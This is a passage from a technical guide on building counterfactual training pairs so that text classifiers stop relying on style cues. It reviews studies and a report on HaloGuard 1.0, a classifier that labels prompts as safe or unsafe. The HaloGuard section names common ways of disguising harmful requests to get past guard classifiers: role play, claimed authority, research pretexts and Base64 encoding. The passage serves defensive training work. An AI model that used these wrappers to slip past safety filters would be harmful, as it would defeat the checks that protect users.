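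Making the signature somewhat noisy hardly helps. If t equals the label plus noise with variance 0.1, least squares gives t a weight of 10/13 and r and s only 1/13 each. On human-written text, this classifier would correctly identify about 1% of the negative examples.

Now suppose the dataset contains human-written originals with both labels, and a language model has edited each one to reverse its label. Half the texts under each label are edits, so t by itself does not predict the label. A *linear* classifier therefore gives t no weight, and its weights on r and s are 1/2 and 0, the same as without t.

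A neural network can also use combinations of features. In edited texts, s equals *minus* the label plus noise. Multiplying by t reverses the sign in those texts only, which gives

t × s = y + noise

in both kinds of text. The network can trust the cue in original text and invert it in edited text. This product is as informative as s was before anyone made the pairs, so least squares puts 1/3 on r and 1/3 on the product. On real text t is +1, the product is simply s, and the classifier behaves as if it had never trained on pairs.

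| Training data | Accuracy on real text, cue linked to label as in the originals | Accuracy on real text, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One class human-written, the other synthetic | 50% | 50% |
| Human originals and model edits, network recognises the edits | 92% | 50% |
| Both members of each pair in the same style | 84% | 84% |

The second row is hard to notice in practice, because a test set from the same source as the originals gives 92%.

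The damage depends on how well the network recognises the edits. Suppose it identifies a text's origin correctly with probability q, and let k = 2q − 1. The least-squares weights are then

(2 − k²) / (4 − k²) for r

k / (4 − k²) for the product of s and the *estimated* origin

With perfect recognition (q = 1), both are 1/3. At q = 0.8 they are about 0.45 and 0.16, and at q = 0.5, which is chance level, they are 1/2 and 0. Reliance on the cue therefore falls gradually as the signature gets fainter.

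Both texts in a counterfactual pair should have the same style and origin. Within each style, the cue then predicts the right label for one text and the wrong label for the other, so a classifier can't use style to tell when the cue is right. If a language model writes the edited text, it should also rewrite the original without changing its label, or write both texts from scratch.

The calculation shows only that a network could learn to invert the cue. Doing so requires a detectable difference between the originals and the edits, which a developer can check for by training a separate classifier to tell them apart. If that classifier does no better than chance on new pairs, the edits probably carry little signature for the main classifier to use.

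### Varied styles within each label

The requirement for the whole dataset is that every style should be equally common under every label:

P(style | harmful) = P(style | harmless)

A dataset in which every text has the same style meets this condition, but it doesn't train a classifier on other styles. A better rule is to vary style within each label while keeping the mix of styles the same across labels. In a dataset of pairs, a developer can do this by choosing a random style for each pair and using it for both texts.

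Abbasiantaeb and colleagues measured how much it helps to vary the style and topic of synthetic training dialogues. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 1,000 dialogues from definitions of the intents alone, in several versions. In one version, each prompt also described how the user writes, for example in polite questions, bare keywords, commands, slang with emojis or aggressive demands. In another, the prompt gave details of the topic, such as the destination and the number of travellers. The remaining versions had both kinds of detail or neither. They trained two small models on each version and tested them on human-written messages from a company's trip-planning assistant and from SGD, a public collection of dialogues.

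| Instructions in the prompt | Llama 3.2 1B, company | Llama 3.2 1B, public | DistilRoBERTa, company | DistilRoBERTa, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Topic only | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Style only | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| Topic and style | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |

Varying the style improved accuracy in all four columns, by 1.8 to 9.1 points. Varying the topic helped Llama but hurt DistilRoBERTa, and varying both gave lower accuracy than varying style alone in three of the four columns.

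The researchers believe that varied style kept the classifiers from associating a style with an intent. A simpler explanation, which also supports varying the style, is that the varied messages were more like real ones. The ablation can't distinguish between the two. In the version without instructions, one model wrote the messages for every intent from the same kind of prompt, so style may already have differed little between intents.

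### Setting the style early or late

A developer who already has plain synthetic texts could restyle them instead of generating new ones. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues built models for this by having a language model reword real users' messages in its own style. They then trained smaller models to turn the reworded messages back into the originals, which taught them to make machine-written messages sound human. One version also received earlier messages from a particular user and imitated that user's style.

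Setting the style in the original prompt gave higher accuracy than any of the restyling models in three of the four combinations of classifier and test set. The exception was Llama on the public data, where the model that imitated a particular user reached 79.0%, compared with 78.1% for setting the style in the prompt.

Restyling can also make labels wrong. One of the models changed the intent in 7.41% of cases, according to the language model that checked the results. The checker also made mistakes, so the figure is approximate. If errors occurred independently at this rate in both texts of a pair, about one pair in seven would contain at least one text with a changed intent. A filter can remove many of these texts, but it also reduces the amount of data. On the public data, filtering raised the accuracy of DistilRoBERTa trained on the user-imitating model's output from 80.9% to 83.1%.

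### Using one generator for both labels

The simplest way to control style is to have one language model write every text. This removes the difference between human and machine writing, and it would have prevented the drop from 0.84 to 0.38. But the model may still write differently for each label. For instance, hypothesis-only classifiers correctly predicted the labels of GPT-4's inference examples more often than those of the crowd workers' examples.

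Differences between prompts can also give away the label. In the fake news data, the same generator paraphrased text under one prompt and invented it under another. Wu and colleagues found clearer boundaries between the classes in synthetic data than in human-written data, and they suspect this is because the model is given the label before it writes each text. Asking for both members of a pair in the same style and format reduces these differences, but a developer still has to audit the result.

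### Rewriting everything into one style

A language model can also remove style from existing texts by rewriting them all in the same neutral way. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Truth over Tricks* on 16 datasets for detecting misinformation. They first had Llama 3 8B rewrite the texts so that a style went with the label. For example, false texts might sound negative and true ones positive in the training set, and the reverse in the test set. They then applied one of three remedies to the training and test texts: paraphrasing them, summarizing them in a way meant to keep only what matters for their truth, or neutralizing the suspect style.

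Without any planted style, BERT's average accuracy was 78.1%. The table shows what happened when a style went with the label:

| Style tied to the label | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
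| Imitation of a young or old author | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation of a male or female author | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

An accuracy below 10% means the classifier's predictions matched the style almost every time. Three methods for reducing bias during training did little better, with accuracies of 6.8% to 17.0% for sentiment, tone and word choice. DeBERTa, another classifier in the study, even improved at classifying sentiment on two unrelated datasets after training on misinformation data with planted sentiment.

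The remedies recovered much of the loss, but none worked best for every style. A paraphrase replaces many words, so it helps most when word choice is the cue. It tends to keep the mood of a text, which may be why it helped so little against sentiment. Even the best result in the first three rows is almost 15 points below the original 78.1%. Combining remedies can help. On a vaccine dataset with planted sentiment, adding a summary to neutral rewriting raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 44.8% to 69.2%.

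These are severe tests, because the planted styles were strong and the test set reversed them. Llama was much worse at imitating writers of a given age or gender. Human judges could hardly recognise these imitations, and the classifiers learned little from them. In those two rows, the remedies lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 points. Wan and colleagues think the rewriting may subtly change whether a text is true. A developer who applies neutral rewriting to data without a strong style shortcut should expect a similar small loss.

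### Rewriting only the suspicious texts

An earlier method tried to save effort by rewriting selected texts. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, gave each training text a score for how much its surface differed from texts with other labels. They represented a text d by a list of numbers, g(d), that reflects which distinctive words it contains and where they occur. The score is

1 − average similarity between g(d) and g(d′)

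where the average runs over all texts d′ with a different label, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The method selects the texts with the highest scores and has GPT-3.5 Turbo write several new versions of each with the same label. A second request to the model checks the label. The version with the lowest score then replaces the original. This process repeats until the surface features have similar distributions under every label, and it doesn't require anyone to identify suspicious words.

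RAZOR reduced the use of "no" and "not" by 36.2% in a sample of 500 claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims that a piece of evidence supports or refutes. These words are a known shortcut for predicting "refutes". With RAZOR, BERT's accuracy on a version of the test set designed to exclude such shortcuts rose from 64.10% to 66.66%, and its F1 score rose from 69.81% to 73.78%. When BERT was trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, its F1 score rose from 62.75% to 67.86%. These gains are modest, and most of the negations remained.

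RAZOR balances words and their positions, but not whether a person or GPT-3.5 wrote the text. Its output contains both kinds of text. If more of the rewritten texts belong to one label, signs of GPT-3.5's writing become a new cue for that label. The published scores do not rule this out, because RAZOR's own measure covers only the features it was built to balance.

### Crossing every style with every label

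A developer can also keep several styles and use all of them under each label, instead of removing the differences in style. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, tried this with human-written and machine-written news. Their first classifiers trained on fake news from both people and ChatGPT, but on genuine news only from people. RoBERTa-large learned to treat machine-written text as fake, so it recognised only 24.24% of genuine articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

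Adding paraphrased genuine articles to the training set raised this figure to 90.70%. Accuracy on human-written fake news also rose, from 77.97% to 84.46%. All ten classifiers in the study improved on both kinds of article when tested on news from the same source. The improvement on human-written fake news fits the shortcut explanation, because human writing had been a sign of genuine news while every genuine training article was human-written.

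A balanced training mix still left accuracy uneven. In experiments by Su, Cardie and Nakov, RoBERTa-large trained on equal shares of all four combinations of origin and label was most accurate on machine-written fakes and least accurate on human-written genuine news. Training on human-written articles alone gave more even results across the four groups. This is also consistent with the rule, since human-only training data has the same origin under both labels.

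The researchers tested five classifiers on four groups of articles from a different source, and the change in accuracy was better with the mix in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The second source was small, with 97 fake articles of each kind. On its human-written genuine news, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell 44 points with the mix and 52 without it, so most of that drop had some other cause.

Including texts from every origin under every label works for differences that a developer can produce on purpose. It takes more examples as the number of styles grows, because 10 styles and 2 labels make 20 groups, each of which needs enough examples. Counterfactual pairs make the groups easier to balance, since each pair adds one text to each label in the same style.

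### What uniform style costs on real traffic

A single style is easy to balance, but users of a deployed classifier write in many. Results for the company's trip-planning assistant give some idea of how much this matters. Leaving style out of the prompts lowered Llama's accuracy by 9.1 points on the company's messages and 3.3 points on the public ones, and DistilRoBERTa's by 2.8 and 1.8 points.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who wrote the messages. A limited group of trained crowd workers usually writes public datasets, while the company's users come from many regions and backgrounds. The company's sentences vary more in length, with a mean of 5.77 words and a standard deviation of 6.33, compared with a mean of 8.09 and a standard deviation of 5.00 in the public data. The company's data also has a more varied vocabulary by the researchers' measures, but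 part of that difference could come from the dataset's smaller size, since words repeat more often as a collection grows. A developer who tests only on a public dataset may therefore underestimate how much uniform style harms a classifier's performance.

Styles from a list do not fully replace real users either. With the full synthetic datasets, which included varied topics and styles and a filter for wrong labels, accuracy was still below that of training on human-written messages:

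| Classifier and test set | Trained on human-written messages | Trained on synthetic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, company | 84.3% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, public | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa, company | 85.1% | 73.5% |
| DistilRoBERTa, public | 92.8% | 83.2% |

The human-written training data came from the same source as the test data, so classifiers trained on it may do better on these tests partly because the two datasets share cues, and not only because they learn the intents better.

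In Wan and colleagues' neutral rewriting method, a language model has to rewrite every incoming text before the deployed classifier labels it, which makes each request slower and more expensive. Without that step, a classifier trained only on neutral text would have to handle slang, fragments and anger. Varied pairs make the dataset harder to build, but the finished classifier can label users' messages without rewriting them first.

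## How to generate the pairs with a language model

People write good pairs, but slowly, and a dataset with varied styles may need tens of thousands of texts. Researchers have been automating label-flipping edits since about 2020, and most of the steps in the procedure below exist because of faults in their early methods.

### From antonyms to prompts

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced the words that decide a review's sentiment with their antonyms. To find these words, they trained a simple classifier and took the words with the largest weights. They kept a word only if the data contained a nearly identical sentence with another word in its place and the opposite label. For example, they would keep "amazing" from "This was an amazing book" if the data also contained "This was a boring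 book" with a negative label.

These swaps turned "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive sentence about a free book that sounded interesting. The word "free" had been a sign of a negative review, but its weight shrank from −1.41 to −0.92 after training on both versions.

Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.4% on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, but fell from 81.6% to 74.2% on the original test reviews. The search had found only 32 words that decided the sentiment. When annotators supplied 282 words instead, swapping antonyms gave 85.7% accuracy on the edited reviews, close to the 86.9% from human-written pairs. The weak point for sentiment was therefore the choice of words. Swapping antonyms doesn't work for properties that don't depend on single words, such as whether a request is harmful.

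In *Polyjuice*, Wu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on pairs of sentences so that a user could request a type of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including negation, insertion, deletion and a change of quantifier. But *AutoCAD* (2022) points out that the user could not request a label, so people still had to label the results.

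GPT-3 could edit examples toward a particular label, but its edits were repetitive. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used it to reverse the labels of MNLI examples, and about 1,400 of some 9,500 edits used negation, such as changing "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135". Training on these edits lowered accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, from 68.2% to 64.4%.

Their own method first searches about 7 million texts for one that resembles the original but contradicts it. It then gives words from that text to GPT-3 to use in the edit. With this method, the tax example became "My taxes are probably over $135". The number of negations halved, and accuracy on HANS rose to 72.6%.

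When Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand, however, about 40% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers still improved, probably because the edits were a small addition to a large human-labelled dataset. For film reviews, the wrong labels would have made up less than 3% of the training data. A dataset consisting entirely of generated pairs would have no human-labelled data to dilute the errors.

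Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, added an automatic label check. They divided each SNLI premise into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and had GPT-3 fill the gap to produce a target label. Simple rules removed outputs that copied the prompt, repeated too much of the hypothesis or relied on a negation word. A DeBERTa classifier then measured how far each edit had raised the probability of the target label l′:

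p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

Here P is the original premise, P′ is the edited premise and H is the unchanged hypothesis. The method kept the edits with a large increase. Human annotators agreed with the target label for 83.1% of a sample, compared with 82.6% for crowd workers' edits.

Chen and colleagues added this data to 100,000 SNLI examples and trained RoBERTa-large on the combined set. On one set of test pairs, the model classified both members correctly 60.3% of the time, up from 51.1% without the added data. Adding human-written pairs gave 54.1%, but there were far fewer of them, so the comparison does not show that the generated pairs were better.

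A classifier used as a filter can also pass on its own shortcuts. If DeBERTa treats shared words as a sign of entailment, it will accept edits that merely add shared words. The rules against overlap and negation offer some protection, but only against those two cues.

Many researchers now ask a language model for the edit. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) prompts the model for the "minimal necessary change" that reverses the sentiment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) names the target label in the prompt and forbids any change to the hypothesis. *iFlip* (2026) has the model revise its edit repeatedly in response to feedback.

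When part of the input is held fixed, the rest can still differ in style. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes pairs for training a model that grades answers. One example pairs an answer containing illegal instructions with a refusal to answer the same question. If most of the acceptable answers in a dataset were refusals, the grader could learn to accept answers that contain an apology.

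### CoBA and larger rewrites

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives up minimal edits in favour of more varied text. GPT-4o-mini breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger", "feels" and "incredibly fresh". For each of five classifiers trained on the original data, the method lists the five words that most affect the classifier's answer. If a word appears on most of the lists, the method treats it as deciding the label, and treats the other listed words as possible shortcuts.

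The language model then rewrites the triples that contain deciding words and keeps those that contain possible shortcuts. The method shuffles the remaining triples, deletes a few and swaps gendered words. Finally, the model writes a new text from the edited set of triples.

On reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, this method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2%. *AutoCAD*, which fills gaps in the original text, reached 86.1%. On ordinary film reviews, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4%, but most of that gain probably came from having more text. A version that rebuilt the reviews from their unmodified triples reached 94.9%, and shuffling without the gender swap reached 95.7%, slightly better than the full method.

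The vote can also misclassify words, because five classifiers trained on the same biased data may all rely on the same shortcut, or differ on words that really express the property. One negative review in the paper calls a film's timeline "screwed up" and concludes that the film is "not great". CoBA reversed the conclusion but kept "screwed up", while a human editor changed both. Many edits like CoBA's would train a classifier to ignore real criticism.

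Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a text to triples loses information and may create new spurious patterns. They did not measure how accurate the rewrites were. The new text may also differ from the original in order, detail and sentence structure, so the two are not a strict counterfactual pair.

### The procedure, with a worked pair

Suppose a delivery company wants a classifier that separates complaints from neutral enquiries. A developer asks a language model to make a customer's complaint neutral. The first row of this invented example shows a likely result, and the other two show how the steps below would improve it.

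| Draft | Complaint | Neutral enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| First | "parcel due tuesday, its friday, 3rd time this month. not good enough" | "Hello, I would like to enquire about the status of my parcel, which was scheduled for delivery on Tuesday. I would appreciate any update you could provide. Thank you for your assistance." |
| Second | "hi, parcel was due tuesday and its friday now. third late one this month, not good enough" | "hi, parcel was due tuesday and its friday now. im away saturday, can it go next door" |
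| Final | "hi, parcel was due tuesday and its friday now. third late one this month, can you actually fix this" | "hi, parcel was due tuesday and its friday now. im away from saturday, can it go to next door" |

1. Write down the intended property and its near misses. Here, a complaint is a message that expresses dissatisfaction with the company's service. A near miss looks like one class but belongs to the other. Examples are a customer who mentions a late parcel only to redirect it, one who asks how the complaints process works, and one who complains very politely.

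2. List the cues to hold fixed. For each feature, ask whether changing it alone would change the correct label. Spelling, greeting, politeness, length and the day of the week would not, so they go on the list. In the first draft, almost all of these differ between the two texts.

3. Generate both texts in one call, in the style of a real example. The prompt could include a customer's message about something else, such as "hi, ordered the blue one and got green. whats the best way to swap it". It would ask for a complaint and an enquiry that this customer might have written about the same late parcel. The second draft is the result. One model has now written both texts, so origin no longer separates them.

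4. Check each label with a second model. Give it the definition and one text at a time, without the intended label or the other half of the pair. It should reject an enquiry that ends "is it actually coming this time", because "this time" implies earlier failures. A model from a different developer is less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes. People should also label a random sample. Even if they find no errors in 100 texts, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

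5. Match the lengths. The texts in the first draft have 12 and 32 words, while those in the second have 17 each. The developer should also compare the two classes as a whole. If the enquiry is slightly longer in most pairs, length predicts the label even though no single pair looks wrong.

6. Remove refusals and template phrases. "Thank you for your assistance" is typical of a language model, and a search for phrases that occur mostly under one label would find it. Whenever one text has to go, its partner should go too. Otherwise the remaining text adds its topic and style to only one label. This matters most for sensitive subjects, where a model may refuse to write the harmful text but not the harmless one.

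7. Keep each pair and all its variants in one data split. Translations, paraphrases and reformatted copies should carry the identifier of the pair they came from, and the developer should assign identifiers, not texts, to training or testing. A paraphrase of a training text makes a test too easy. If only one member of a pair is in the training set, the other resembles a training text with the opposite label, which could raise or lower the score.

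8. Measure what is left. A surface-only classifier, a table of cues and a classifier for the source of each text can all reveal remaining differences. Suppose "can" appears in 60% of the enquiries and 20% of the complaints, an odds ratio of 6. The second draft has this fault because only the enquiry asks for something. The developer could request some pairs in which both texts contain a request, as in the final draft, and some in which neither does. The new pairs then have to pass steps 4 to 7 as well.

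Taking a few dozen pairs through all eight steps before generating thousands avoids wasted work, since most of the faults come from the prompt.

### HaloGuard 1.0

*HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026), a technical report by the company Astroware AI, describes a large dataset built in much this way. The company made the dataset to train a guard classifier, which labels prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe. It released the classifier in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

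Generation began with a written safety policy divided into 2,940 subcategories. The entry for each harmful subcategory lists words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests most easily confused with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant", and the easily confused requests include those about forensic science and lighting a campfire.

The developers collected prompts from real users and from the training portions of public benchmarks to use as style examples. In a single call, a language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless "twin", both in the style of one of these examples. The twin keeps the topic and, where possible, the sensitive vocabulary, but the user's intent is legitimate.

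Each twin uses one of nine framings: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. It also refers to real laws, court cases, agencies or similar details. During development, a search-based check found errors in about 3% of these references, and the developers corrected them.

People often try to get past a guard classifier by disguising a harmful request as role play, claiming special authority, or encoding the text. To keep such wrappers from becoming a shortcut, the developers applied the same wrappers to both sides of a pair, including role play, research pretexts, code blocks and encodings such as Base64.

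The language model tended to write texts about one length band longer than requested. The developers compensated by changing how often they requested each length, and they kept very short prompts from getting longer. They also had a model rewrite some texts to sound less polished.

A second model compares each record with the policy and rewrites those that no longer match it. It skips encoded texts because it cannot decode them. Other filters remove refusals and empty or malformed prompts. Each original prompt, its twin and all their wrapped and translated versions go into the same split.

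Of the 1,259,451 records in the released dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The developers counted 155,769 harmless twins in the larger pool they compiled the release from, so the number of complete pairs in the released data is unclear.

A classifier could use the nine framings themselves as a shortcut. A twin that cites a statute or takes a historian's perspective differs from its harmful partner in framing as well as intent. Wrapping some harmful prompts in educational or research pretexts should weaken this cue, but the developers do not report how well framing alone predicts the label. An auditor could test this by training a classifier only on whether a prompt mentions laws, cases, statistics or word origins.

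### When a script became a sign of harm

An early version of the dataset included translations of the harmful prompts but not of the harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. For example, it classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty.

The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt and its twin into 46 languages. But translation introduced cues of its own. Language models tend to turn slang into formal prose, so the developers told the translating model to name the original's tone first and then keep it. A Swahili refusal had also entered the data under a harmless label because the filter recognised only English phrases, so they added a filter that compares a text's meaning with 16 known refusals in several languages.

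They also used a model to check that the harmful translations kept their intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. They turned this check off for Amharic and some other African languages. An automatic label check can therefore fail in the languages for which human reviewers are hardest to find.

The table shows results for the smaller classifier, along with the share of harmful prompts in each language group's part of the dataset.

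| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |

The developers describe the repair as partial, but they compare the other languages with a 4.3% rate for English that comes from different benchmarks. In the table itself, the rates for Arabic script and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are less than one percentage point above the English rate, so the repair may have worked better for these languages than the developers suggest. For the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, however, the classifier still flags about two thirds of safe prompts.

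The developers partly attribute the high number of false alarms in those two groups to their small share of harmful prompts, but this conflicts with their own figures, in which three groups with even smaller shares have far fewer false alarms.

The results for the two weak groups may also each come from a single language. The developers present the table as an internal evaluation, but its overall averages match a simple average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark. That benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi, and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

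Translating in pairs did not fully balance the dataset either. In most languages, the models refused to translate between 5% and 20% of the harmful prompts, which left some harmless prompts without a harmful partner. Partly as a result, harmful prompts are now more common in English than in any other language group. Language still predicts the label to some degree, but in the opposite direction from before.

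### What the benchmark scores measure

Across seven English-language safety benchmarks, the smaller classifier had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100. The best of the eight other open guard classifiers in the comparison scored 87.0. The larger version scored 92.0 according to the report's summary and 92.1 according to its results table. The report also gives two false-alarm rates for the larger version, 3.5% and 4.7%, so it is unclear whether it flags fewer safe prompts than the smaller one, whose rate is 4.3%.

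The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the classifiers' errors and decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting those labels raised the smaller model's F1 score to 95.3. But they judged the labels by their own policy and reviewed only errors. Some answers scored as correct may have matched wrong labels, so the corrected score is probably too high.

These scores do not isolate the effect of the counterfactual pairs, because the developers did not train a version without them and the classifier also differs from its competitors in its policy, wrappers, ordinary harmless prompts and starting model.

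HaloGuard's lead could also come partly from similarities between its training data and the tests. Training prompts from the same sources as ToxicChat and WildGuardTest served as style examples for its data, and the larger version had its biggest advantages over the best competing score on those two tests (8.9 and 7.3 points). To isolate the effect of the pairs, the developers could train the same model on the same number of texts, with unrelated harmless prompts in place of the twins.

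## How to train on pairs and test whether the shortcut is gone

A classifier can train on pairs as it would on any other labelled texts. The developer still has to decide how many pairs to mix with ordinary data, whether to put both members of a pair in the same training step, and whether the loss should compare them directly.

### How many pairs to add

In the linear model of counterfactual pairs, a label-flipping edit reverses the relation between a surface cue and the label. If a share p of the training texts are edits and the rest are originals, the correlation between the cue and the label is

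(1 − 2p) × its original strength

It falls to half at p = 0.25, reaches zero at p = 0.5 and turns negative beyond that. Real classifiers behave roughly this way. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), researchers replaced growing shares of the original training texts with counterfactuals in three tasks, including sexism detection. Performance fell steadily on data from the same source. On other data, it rose and then fell, and was best with equal shares of originals and counterfactuals. The researchers suspect that classifiers trained on too many edits learn cues specific to the edits.

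The formula does not explain every decline. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding valid counterfactuals equal to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on every out-of-distribution test. Accuracy on those tests began to fall when the added counterfactuals equalled 85% of the original dataset, although edits still made up less than half of the combined texts. Poor edits or a recognisable source signature are more likely causes of that decline.

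If a language model wrote both members of each pair, the pairs are balanced on their own, but adding them to the ordinary data only dilutes the correlation there. Mixing 1,000 ordinary texts with 1,000 pairs (2,000 texts) leaves a third of the original correlation.

Training on several different edits of the same text can also help. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the language model T5 on natural language inference examples, with one to four human-written counterfactuals per original. Average accuracy on five out-of-distribution tests rose from 58.6% with one counterfactual per original to 64.5% with four. Training on 20,000 originals alone gave 61.2%. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples as counterfactuals were added, so the variety of edits may not explain the whole increase.

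### Keeping the members together and pushing them apart

Training updates a model on one small group of examples at a time, called a batch. Shuffling usually puts the members of a pair in different batches. Qiu and colleagues compared this with keeping them together, and they also tested a *contrastive loss*, which acts on the model's internal representations of texts instead of its answers. For a text i and another text p with the same label, the loss is

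−log [ exp(s(i,p)/τ) / ( exp(s(i,p)/τ) + Σ exp(s(i,n)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two representations, the sum covers all texts n in the batch with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the loss penalises close neighbours. The loss is small when texts with the same label are close together and texts with different labels, including a text and its own counterfactual, are far apart.

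The table shows BERT's average accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

| Training on human-written pairs | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, ordinary loss | 86.3% | 52.7% |
| Same batch, ordinary loss | 86.6% | 53.5% |
| Shuffled, with contrastive loss | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| Same batch, with contrastive loss | 87.7% | 55.6% |

Keeping pairs together in a batch takes no extra compute, but alone it helps little, and it slightly lowered T5's accuracy on natural language inference. The contrastive loss helped more. Qiu and colleagues argue that the ordinary loss makes the model concentrate on the edited words, because only those words differ within a pair. Comparing the other texts in the batch, which differ in many ways, makes the model use more of the text. Increasing the batch size stopped helping once batches were very large, perhaps because the other texts outweighed the counterfactual.

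The contrastive loss also works without pairs. RoBERTa averaged 89.3% on the sentiment tests when trained with a contrastive loss on ordinary reviews and back-translated copies (translated into another language and back). When trained on human-written pairs, it averaged 87.7% without the loss and 89.9% with it. A developer who adds both pairs and a contrastive loss should therefore test each one separately.

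### SALAD

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, combined a contrastive loss with counterfactuals from GPT-4o-mini. Their method builds three versions of each training text:

- The *anchor* is the original.
- The *positive* is a copy in which a marker for an unknown word replaces some unimportant words. To find these, the method deletes one part of speech at a time, such as all determiners, and measures how much a fine-tuned classifier's accuracy falls. A part of speech counts as unimportant if the drop is below a threshold.
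- The *negative* is a counterfactual with the opposite label.

If d is the distance between two representations, the contrastive loss is

L_CL = max(0, average[d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative)] + margin)

Suppose the margin is 1, the positive is 0.4 from the anchor and the negative is 0.9 from it. The loss is then 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the negative is at least 1 further away than the positive. Training minimises a mixture of this and the ordinary classification loss L_CE:

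L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_CL

Bae and colleagues used RoBERTa-large as the classifier and chose λ separately for each task. The human-written pairs in the table come from earlier crowdsourcing.

| Test data | Originals only | Human-written pairs | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, human-edited reviews | 92.3% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Sentiment, four other sources | 85.6% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Sexism, human-edited posts | 49.2% | 91.8% | 88.5% |
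| Sexism, another collection | 81.0% | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| Inference, human-edited examples | 69.9% | 71.6% | 80.9% |
| Inference, hard part of MNLI | 73.6% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

SALAD beat training on originals alone in every row, but its counterfactuals account for only part of the gain. On inference, adding the counterfactuals without the contrastive loss lowered accuracy on MNLI to 68.8%. On sentiment, a method that randomly swaps, inserts and deletes words, without using counterfactuals, reached 90.4% on the four other sources, which gave it almost three quarters of SALAD's gain.

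The design also allows shortcuts. People wrote the anchors and GPT-4o-mini wrote the negatives, so a model can reduce the contrastive loss just by representing whether a person or an LLM wrote the text. The search for unimportant words has a similar weakness, because it relies on a classifier that may already use a shortcut. If that classifier depends on actors' names, deleting nouns will make it perform worse, and the method will leave the names in place.

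### Choosing which edits people should label

Before language models could reliably label their own edits, human labelling was the main cost. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* reduced that cost with *active selection*, which concentrates on edits for which the models' predictions are uncertain. People labelled 100 of 1,000 edits, and a second classifier then labelled the other 900 from the original text and label, the edited text, and the main classifier's predictions for both texts. The second classifier could learn, for example, that adding "supposed to be" before "amazing" often reverses the sentiment.

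The main classifier was trained on short film-review sentences. Its error rate on Yelp reviews was 15.7% without edits, 13.1% with edits labelled this way, and 10.4% when active selection was added. When the main classifier labelled the edits itself, the error rate was 15.8%, about the same as without edits, presumably because its mistakes went into the new labels.

Active selection is still useful for choosing which generated pairs people should check. But a classifier can be confident when it follows a shortcut, so people should also check a random sample.

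### Label-preserving edits at three levels

Contrastive training works in the opposite direction for label-preserving edits. The two versions have the same label, so their representations should be close together. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, used such edits for detecting social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. They built training sets in which a feature such as sentiment matched the label, with happy bots and angry humans for instance, and reversed the pattern in the test set. A language model from DeepSeek then rewrote the training tweets to change the feature and keep whatever distinguished bots from humans. Zheng and colleagues used the rewrites in three ways:

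- At the text level, they chose a mixture of original and rewritten tweets for each account so that its five tweets were balanced in tone.
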